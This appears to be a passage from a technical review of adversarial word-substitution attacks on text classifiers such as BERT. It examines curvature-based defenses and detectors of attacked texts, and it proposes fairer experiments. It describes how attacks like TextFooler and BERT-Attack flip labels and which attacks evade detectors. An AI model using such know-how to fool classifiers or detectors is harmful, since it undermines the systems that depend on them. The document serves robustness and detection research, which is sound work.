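A simpler defense did better than either method in some of these tests. Yang and colleagues trained the word embeddings so that each word is close to its synonyms and far from randomly chosen words. Their CNN classified 81.1 percent of IMDB reviews correctly under PWWS, compared with 76.3 percent for GBM. On Yahoo it was slightly behind GBM, at 65.1 versus 66.2 percent. Neither the GBM paper nor the S-GBT paper includes this result in its comparisons, although both include Yang and colleagues' figures for other defenses.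 Yang and colleagues' method reduces the distance between a word and its synonyms, so it can make a classifier more robust to synonyms without flattening its boundary.

### Certificates and attacks

Both papers call some of their results certified accuracy, but S-GBT's 90.7 percent on Yahoo and GBM's 84.3 percent on IMDB are accuracies under the PSO attack. "Certified" normally means that a proof shows no permitted change to a text would alter the classifier's prediction, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search didn't find such a change.

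The inequality bounds the outputs of an intermediate layer. Certifying a text would require extending that bound through the final layer to the margin F, then showing that no permitted set of swaps could lower F to zero. Neither paper reports what share of texts pass this test.

For the BiLSTM, the limits cover only the last step of reading in each direction. Most words affect that step only through the network's memory, and the inequality doesn't limit how much a swap changes the memory. The published second derivatives for a word and the stored memory also omit the terms that arise because the word affects the gates that control how much of the memory gets through, so the resulting numbers aren't always upper limits.

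### Separating curvature from steepness

Bouri and colleagues attribute the large gains under PSO to lower curvature, because PSO can exploit interactions between swaps. But on Yahoo, the published gains are almost as large under PWWS, which changes one word at a time. The CNN gains 22.4 points under PWWS and 23.4 under PSO, and the BiLSTM gains 21.0 and 21.2. The different ways of counting texts probably produced most of the gain under both attacks.

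Even a real gain in robustness would not have shown that lower curvature caused it, because the CNN's curvature penalty also lowers steepness. The CNNs also had different activation functions, with GBM's using ReLUs and S-GBT's using tanh, whose output can't go above 1 however strongly a filter responds.

Lower penalties also don't guarantee a less steep classifier, because the penalties don't cover the final layer. In a CNN with ReLUs, scaling down the filters and scaling up the final layer to compensate can halve the GBM penalty without changing any score. Training with GBM reduced this penalty from 10,475 to 4,010 for the CNN on IMDB. Some of that reduction could come from such rescaling, although a separate penalty on large weights discourages it. The S-GBT experiments don't measure the gradient of F or the curvature of the boundary after training.

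A fairer experiment would vary curvature while holding the filters' steepness limits fixed. One way is to replace tanh(z) with a·tanh(z/a). The slope is still at most 1, but the largest second derivative is 0.77/a, so raising a from 1 to 2 halves the curvature limit for the same weights. The actual slopes may rise because the function levels off later, so β would have to be adjusted until the models' margins have equally long gradients at the test texts. The experiment would need four models with the same architecture:

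| | Ordinary steepness | Reduced steepness |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary curvature** | a = 1, no penalty | a = 1, GBM penalty |
| **Reduced curvature** | a = 2, gradients matched to the model above | a = 2, gradients matched to the model above |

All four models should face the same attacks on the same texts, and texts misclassified before the attack should count as errors. If the models in the bottom row classified more texts correctly under attack than those above them, lower curvature would be a plausible reason. Measuring the boundary's principal curvatures and its distance from each text would then show whether the boundary had become flatter and whether it had also moved farther from the texts.

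### Other architectures

Bouri and colleagues acknowledge that S-GBT's effectiveness depends on the architecture. In a CNN with ReLUs and max-pooling, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the curvature penalty has nothing to reduce. They recommend smooth activation functions and average pooling, although their own CNN uses max-pooling. The penalty is also useless for layers that are linear in their input, such as the core of S4, a model for long sequences to which Bouri and Saoud applied GBM. Limiting first derivatives in S4, without any curvature penalty, raised accuracy under PWWS to 49.4 percent on IMDB. S-GBT also covers only word replacements, not insertions or deletions.

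The S-GBT paper doesn't test the method on transformers. The GBM paper reports that a classifier using BERT kept an accuracy of 90.6 percent under the TextFooler attack, compared with 10.3 percent for ordinary BERT. But BERT's weights were frozen, and the penalty limited only how the layers on top respond to BERT's output. It did not limit how much a changed word could alter that output. In the same comparison, FreeLB++, which trains BERT itself on small adversarial changes to its word vectors, reached 45.3 percent. The comparison includes no measurement of curvature, so it doesn't show whether that training flattened BERT's boundary.

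Extending S-GBT to a full transformer would be difficult. For each output of BERT, T would be as large as the full Hessian. Attention also multiplies input vectors together, so its derivatives have no fixed upper limit unless the size of the vectors is limited. Srinivas and colleagues also left attention out of their low-curvature method.

The penalty that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for images avoids both problems, because it needs only gradients at two points and works for any differentiable network. To aim it at the boundary, one could apply it to F at boundary points instead of to the loss at the texts, with z perpendicular to the gradient:

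$$\frac{\|P\,[\nabla F(b+hz)-\nabla F(b)]\|^2}{h^2\,\|\nabla F(b)\|^2}$$

For small h, this is the squared length of the shape operator applied to z. Training couldn't reduce it just by shrinking all the scores. It could reduce it by enlarging the boundary, so the experiment would also have to track curvature times distance.

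## Telling attacked texts from texts that are easy to attack

Whether someone has already tampered with a text is a different question from whether someone could tamper with it successfully. The film review from the first section was an ordinary text that was easy to attack, and it became an attacked text when "wordy" replaced "tedious". The hypothesis that fragile texts lie near a curved boundary concerns ordinary texts, but much of the evidence cited for it comes from research on detecting attacked ones.

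### Input sharpness

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, detect attacked texts by how far the loss can rise close to them. A detector doesn't know a text's correct label, so they calculate the loss L for the predicted label instead. It is near zero when the classifier is confident. Input sharpness is the largest rise in this loss within a small ball of radius ε around the text's embedding x₀:

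$$S(x_0)=\max_{\|x-x_0\|\le\varepsilon} L(x)-L(x_0)$$

(The formula in the paper leaves out L(x₀), so it gives the highest loss in the ball instead of the rise. This hardly matters for a confident prediction, but it raises the score of an uncertain one.)

No formula gives the maximum for a neural network, so Zheng and colleagues search for it in small steps:

1. Start at x₀ and compute the gradient of the loss.
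2. Move every coordinate by a small amount η, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
3. If the new point is outside the ball, bring it back to the edge.
4. Repeat from the new point, and use the loss at the end as the score.

After a fixed number of steps, the search may have nearly reached the maximum for one text but not for another. The second text would then look less sharp than it is. To see how far each search has come, Zheng and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe gap, which for the point xₖ reached after k steps is

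$$g(x_k)=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla L(x_k)\|-(x_k-x_0)\cdot\nabla L(x_k)$$

This is the further rise in loss that the rest of the ball would offer if the slope at xₖ stayed the same everywhere. It is zero at a maximum, although that maximum may be only a local one. Zheng and colleagues shorten the steps as the gap shrinks and stop when it reaches a preset value, which is the same for every text. (The paper prints √ε instead of ε in the gap, and a minimum where the formula for the step length needs a maximum. As printed, every step would have length zero.)

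Equalizing the gap greatly improved detection, as measured by the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so a useless detector has an AUC of 50 percent. For texts altered by BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose replacement words, a fixed step size gave an AUC of 81.1 percent on the SST-2 film-review sentences and 92.4 percent on AG News. Adaptive steps raised these to 95.4 and 98.7 percent.

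Apart from fairer comparison, the stopping rule itself may contribute to this improvement by helping to separate confident predictions from uncertain ones. At the start of the search the gap is ε‖∇L‖, and for two labels the loss gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the predicted label. The gap for a very confident prediction can therefore be below the preset value before the first step, in which case the search stops immediately and leaves the score close to zero.

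### Detection results

Zheng and colleagues tested the detector on up to 2,000 ordinary and 2,000 attacked texts per dataset, all classified by BERT. The table shows the detector's AUC in percent, with the best AUC among three earlier detectors in parentheses. The last column shows results for attacks by a version of TextFooler with stricter rules on meaning and grammar.

| Dataset | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Stricter TextFooler |
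|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.7 (85.0) | 92.8 (83.4) | 95.4 (86.1) | 75.1 (77.1) |
| IMDB | 94.5 (90.1) | 96.0 (92.8) | 95.7 (92.7) | 90.7 (86.3) |
| AG News | 98.4 (93.3) | 98.8 (94.5) | 98.8 (94.6) | 72.8 (73.2) |

Sharpness was clearly the best detector for the three ordinary attacks. For the stricter attack, it did slightly worse than an earlier method on SST-2 and AG News. The pattern was similar with RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. On AG News, sharpness had an AUC of 95.2 percent for TextFooler and 76.4 percent for the stricter version.

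A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. With a threshold low enough to catch 95 percent of the TextFooler texts, the detector wrongly flagged about 4 percent of ordinary texts on AG News but 30 percent on SST-2. If one in 100 incoming sentences were an attack, only about 3 percent of the flagged SST-2 sentences would be attacks.

### Masking words

Tuck and Verma detect attacked texts from the classifier's internal representation instead of its loss. Their method, GPS, first ranks the words of a text by importance, for example by the length of the loss gradient for each word. It then masks the top 20 words one at a time and measures how sensitive the text's vector (the average of its tokens' final-layer vectors) is to each masking. This sensitivity is one minus the cosine of the angle between the original vector and the vector after masking. A small recurrent network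 uses the resulting sequence of importance and sensitivity values to classify the text as attacked or not.

Tuck and Verma illustrate the method with the sentence "The film was severely awful", in which an attack replaces "awful" with "terrible". Masking "terrible" moves the sentence's representation by 0.028, twice as far as masking "awful" in the original, which moves it by 0.014. They found about the same ratio on average over three datasets, three attacks and two models. Masking a word moved the representation of attacked texts 1.93 times as far as that of the originals when they used the gradient to choose the words, and 1.88 times as far when they chose the words at random.

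The result for random words suggests that the whole text has become less stable, not just the words that the attacker changed. But 20 random words from a short news item will include many of the changed ones. Detection accuracy, averaged over the 18 combinations of dataset, attack and model, was 88.5 percent with words chosen by gradient and 77.5 percent with random words. For the two word-swapping attacks, the detector did better when the ranking placed the altered words near the top (rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.66). GPS may therefore partly be detecting odd word choices.

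Tuck and Verma also ran the sharpness detector, which averaged 85.7 percent. GPS with gradient ranking was more accurate in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four of the five exceptions involved BERT-Attack. Sharpness also transferred poorly between datasets. When Tuck and Verma set its threshold on Yelp reviews and tested it on IMDB, its F1 score, a measure that balances missed attacks against false alarms, fell from 0.91 to 0.76, while GPS stayed at 0.88. A fixed threshold on the loss naturally has this weakness, because the size of the loss depends on how confident a model is on a given kind of text. GPS had trouble with new attacks. When they trained it on misspellings and tested it on BERT-Attack, its F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65, while sharpness stayed at 0.84.

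None of these figures measures boundary curvature. Tuck and Verma take the idea that curvature is high around adversarial texts from earlier research on images, and the doubled sensitivity would be equally consistent with a flat boundary. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that a score called TextCurv is about 25 percent higher for adversarial prompts than for ordinary ones, but the two groups also differ in content and style.

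### Where attacks stop

A typical attack swaps one word after another and stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the attacked text just past the boundary. Zheng and colleagues give this as one reason for the sharpness of attacked texts. Their other reason, which also doesn't depend on the boundary's shape, is that training pushes ordinary texts away from the boundary.

The "tedious" review shows how large this selection effect can be. Its margin was 5.14 before the swap, and afterwards the new label led by 0.40. Suppose the score is linear, so the boundary is flat, and the margin's gradient has length 2 everywhere. The margin can then fall by at most 1 in a ball of radius 0.5.

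| Version of the review | Margin | Loss at the text | Highest loss in the ball | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tedious" | 5.14 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| "wordy" | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.04 | 0.52 |

The attacked version is more than 50 times as sharp as the original, although the decision boundary is flat and the same for both, and the score is equally steep at both. The classifier's confidence would separate the two versions just as well, since it falls from 99.4 percent before the attack to 60 percent after it. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Tuck and Verma include plain confidence among the detectors they compare.

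A fairer comparison would match each attacked text with an untouched one that has the same margin and is equally far from the boundary. If attacked texts were still sharper, closeness could not be the whole explanation. Tuck and Verma could also compare attacked texts with texts that have the same number of words replaced at random, to find out how much of the doubled sensitivity comes from odd wording. They can't tell this from their data, because they kept only successful attacks.

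The selection effect doesn't explain why the stricter TextFooler is so much harder to detect on AG News, since its successful attacks should also end just past the boundary. The ordinary texts may be different, because an attack allowed fewer replacements will succeed mainly on texts that were already close to the boundary. If the comparison used the originals of those texts, they would have been fairly sharp before the attack. This is only a guess, but it fits the fact that two of the earlier detectors also lost more than 20 points of AUC there.

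### Which untouched texts are easy to attack

Only information available before an attack is useful for predicting it. Raina and Gales, whose definition of attackability appeared in the first section, tested how well a classifier's confidence predicts attackability and whether a trained detector does better. They used four transformers of similar size, BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and Electra, to classify film-review sentences with two possible labels and tweets with six possible emotion labels.

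They counted a text as attackable if TextFooler could change its label while changing its meaning by less than 0.15, measured as cosine distance between embeddings. For each of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, they trained a small network to recognize attackable texts from the model's internal text vector. They then averaged the three networks' outputs to predict which new texts would be attackable for Electra, a model not used to train the detector. The comparison method treated the texts with the least confident predictions as attackable.

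The table gives F1 scores, which here combine the share of flagged texts that are attackable with the share of attackable texts that the method flags.

| Attack | Attackable for | Dataset | Electra's confidence | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Electra | film reviews | 0.244 | 0.461 |
| TextFooler | Electra | tweets | 0.457 | 0.516 |
| TextFooler | all four models | film reviews | 0.103 | 0.281 |
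| TextFooler | all four models | tweets | 0.299 | 0.435 |
| BAE | all four models | film reviews | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| BAE | all four models | tweets | 0.583 | 0.582 |

Confidence did even worse than these scores suggest, and probably no better than flagging every text. If a share q of the texts is attackable, flagging every text gives an F1 score of 2q/(1 + q). Confidence scored 0.457 for tweets attackable for Electra, 0.299 for tweets attackable for all four models, and 0.220 for tweets attackable for Electra but not for all of the other three. Flagging everything would give the same scores if these groups made up 29.6, 17.6 and 12.4 percent of the tweets. The last two groups together make up the first, and their percentages add up to 30.0, almost exactly the 29.6 calculated for the first.

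This is surprising, because a text with a small margin should be easier to flip. One possible explanation is that attackability here depends heavily on whether a close enough synonym exists. Another is that confidence is a poor guide to distance from the boundary when scores differ in steepness. Raina and Gales had drawn a similar conclusion for images in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023), where a trained detector also did better than uncertainty.

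The trained detector shows that attackability under TextFooler is partly predictable, even for an unseen model. But it doesn't show why, because the text vector could reflect length, topic or particular words as well as position relative to the boundary. The detector also failed to transfer to BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from a language model. All three methods, including one that averages the confidence of the other three models, scored almost the same on BAE, and again probably did no better than flagging everything. This fits the rank correlations below 0.2 between the two attacks reported in the first section. If different texts are easy to attack with each, a predictor can't do well on both using only the classifier's geometry, and would also have to take into account which words each attack may use.

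### Sampling around an input

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) measure stability without gradients. They add Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and count how many keep its label. The input's persistence is the noise level σ up to which at least 70 percent of the noisy copies keep the label. They find it by bisection, raising σ when more than 70 percent keep the label and lowering it when fewer do.

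If the boundary is flat and at distance d, only the part of the noise perpendicular to it matters, and this part is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. Thirty percent of copies cross when d = 0.524σ, so

$$\sigma_{\text{flat}} = 1.91\,d$$

in any number of dimensions. Curvature changes this a great deal. With d = 0.5, a flat boundary gives a persistence of 0.95. If the boundary wraps around the input with a curvature of 1 in ten directions and is flat in the others, persistence falls to about 0.26. If it bends away with a curvature of −1 in those ten directions, no amount of noise makes 30 percent of copies cross it, provided that the shape continues far enough.

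Persistence thus depends on both the distance to the boundary and the boundary's curvature, including its sign, and resembles the flip rate more than it resembles boundary distance. Dividing persistence by boundary distance would give a rough test of the boundary's shape without second derivatives. A ratio well below 1.91 would suggest that the boundary mostly wraps around the input, and a ratio well above 1.91 would suggest that it mostly bends away. Other nearby boundaries could also lower the ratio, so the test would not replace measuring curvature.

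Bell and colleagues tested only images. For photographs of goldfinches classified by the network VGG16, average persistence was 0.0146 for the originals and 0.0011 for attacked versions. This difference is weak evidence about curvature, because attacks tend to stop near the boundary. Stronger evidence is that persistence dropped sharply at the boundary along a straight line from a goldfinch to its attacked version. If the boundary were flat, persistence would fall to zero there and rise again at the same rate on the other side. They conclude that the boundary curves in favor of the original label, which is plausible, though their plot shows only one pair of images.

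Some of their results on handwritten digits support the selection effect. In three simple single-layer networks, attacked images were more persistent than natural ones, averaging 12.2 compared with 1.9 in the most extreme case. Bell and colleagues explain that fooling these networks took such large changes that the attacked images were very stable. Attacked inputs can therefore be stable or unstable, depending on how far past the boundary the attack carries them.

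For text, one could swap words instead of adding noise, and find the largest share of randomly replaced words at which 70 percent of the copies keep the label. This would avoid points in embedding space that match no text. However, it would measure fragility directly, so it could be an outcome to predict but could not explain fragility.

### A fair test of the hypothesis

The hypothesis about single texts would gain real support if boundary curvature helped to predict which untouched texts flip, after simpler quantities had done what they can. For one classifier, the test could go as follows:

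1. Collect about 4,000 untouched texts of similar length that the model classifies correctly, and set aside 1,000 of them.
2. Estimate each text's flip rate from 500 random word substitutions.
3. Run several attacks on each text, with a limit of one or two changed words, and have people check a sample of the successes for changes in meaning.
4. Record each text's margin, gradient length, confidence, boundary distance and number of permitted replacements.
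5. Measure the most positive and most negative principal curvatures at the nearest boundary point, keep their signs, and multiply them by the boundary distance.
6. On the first 3,000 texts, fit one model that predicts flip rate and attack success from the quantities in step 4, and another that also uses the curvatures.
7. Compare the two models' errors on the 1,000 texts set aside.

The limit in step 3 is necessary because several unrestricted attacks together flip almost every text, leaving hardly any resistant texts to predict. A single attack would not be enough, since the result might depend more on its list of synonyms than on the classifier.

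Step 4 should include boundary distance because curvature could otherwise improve the predictions just by indicating which texts are close to the boundary. For the same reason, the prediction model should allow for nonlinear relationships, such as a flip rate that falls steeply with distance at first and then levels off. As a check, one could shuffle the curvatures among texts at nearly the same distance and fit the second model again. Any improvement that remained after shuffling would not be due to curvature.

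With two labels, the margin and gradient length determine both the Fisher eigenvalue and the confidence, so the eigenvalue and confidence add no information. With more labels, they could add some.

With a thousand texts, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.1 between curvature and what the simpler quantities leave unexplained, which would account for only 1 percent of the remaining variation. If the test found nothing, curvature might still have a tiny effect, but it would be of little use for finding fragile texts.

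The largest principal curvatures may lie in directions that no word swap follows. A more targeted version of step 5 would compute the curvature along each permitted word swap for a text, after removing the part of the swap that is perpendicular to the boundary. If curvature matters for real edits, this version should predict flips better than the extreme curvatures over all directions.

The same test works for a large language model used as a classifier. The wording of the instructions can affect the model's answer, so it is sensible to repeat the test with the instructions reworded.

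### The closest experiments

Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, use unaltered inputs to predict how hard an attack will be, though they study images rather than texts. The attacker alters a street photograph until a detector no longer finds a pedestrian. Before the attack, Xu, Wang and Lu estimate the photograph's distance to the boundary with the second-order formula from the section on crossing the boundary. The rank correlation between this estimate and the number of steps the attack needed was 0.92 to 0.98 for a standard gradient attack and 0.61 to 0.70 for another.

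The standard attack moves in small steps of fixed size, so the number of steps is almost a measure of distance. The high correlations show that a local estimate of distance can work very well when an attacker may move in any direction. It is unclear whether the second derivative contributed anything, because there is no comparison with the simpler estimate F/‖∇F‖. The second derivative also doesn't measure the curvature of the boundary itself.

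For text, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) come closer to the fair test in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*. They study FinBERT, a version of BERT that classifies financial news as positive, negative or neutral, on 190 sentences that it labels correctly. For each sentence, they divide the margin by the fastest rate at which edits can reduce it per unit of change in meaning, as measured by a second language model. This gives a first-order estimate of how much the meaning must change before the label flips.

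They then generated up to 40 paraphrases of each sentence. According to the first-order estimate, the label should have flipped for 97 percent of the sentences within the largest change in meaning they allowed. The paraphrases flipped it for only 39 percent. The gap arises partly because the estimate allows any blend of the paraphrases' effects, including blends no actual sentence produces. More paraphrases would also have produced more flips, since the share rose from 11 percent with 4 paraphrases per sentence to 31 percent with 25.

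The first-order estimate also becomes inaccurate over long distances. In a separate check with artificial blends of words, it matched the true change in score only up to a change in meaning of about 0.03. Every usable paraphrase was at least about 0.25 from its original, more than eight times as far. Second derivatives at the original sentence might also be unreliable over that distance.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also test whether their estimate predicts which sentences flip. They calculate it from FinBERT's responses to the same paraphrases, so the prediction relies on more than the original sentence. The estimate doesn't include boundary curvature. Adding the curvature at each sentence's nearest boundary point would be easy for a model of FinBERT's size, but a test on 190 sentences could detect only a correlation of about 0.2 or more.
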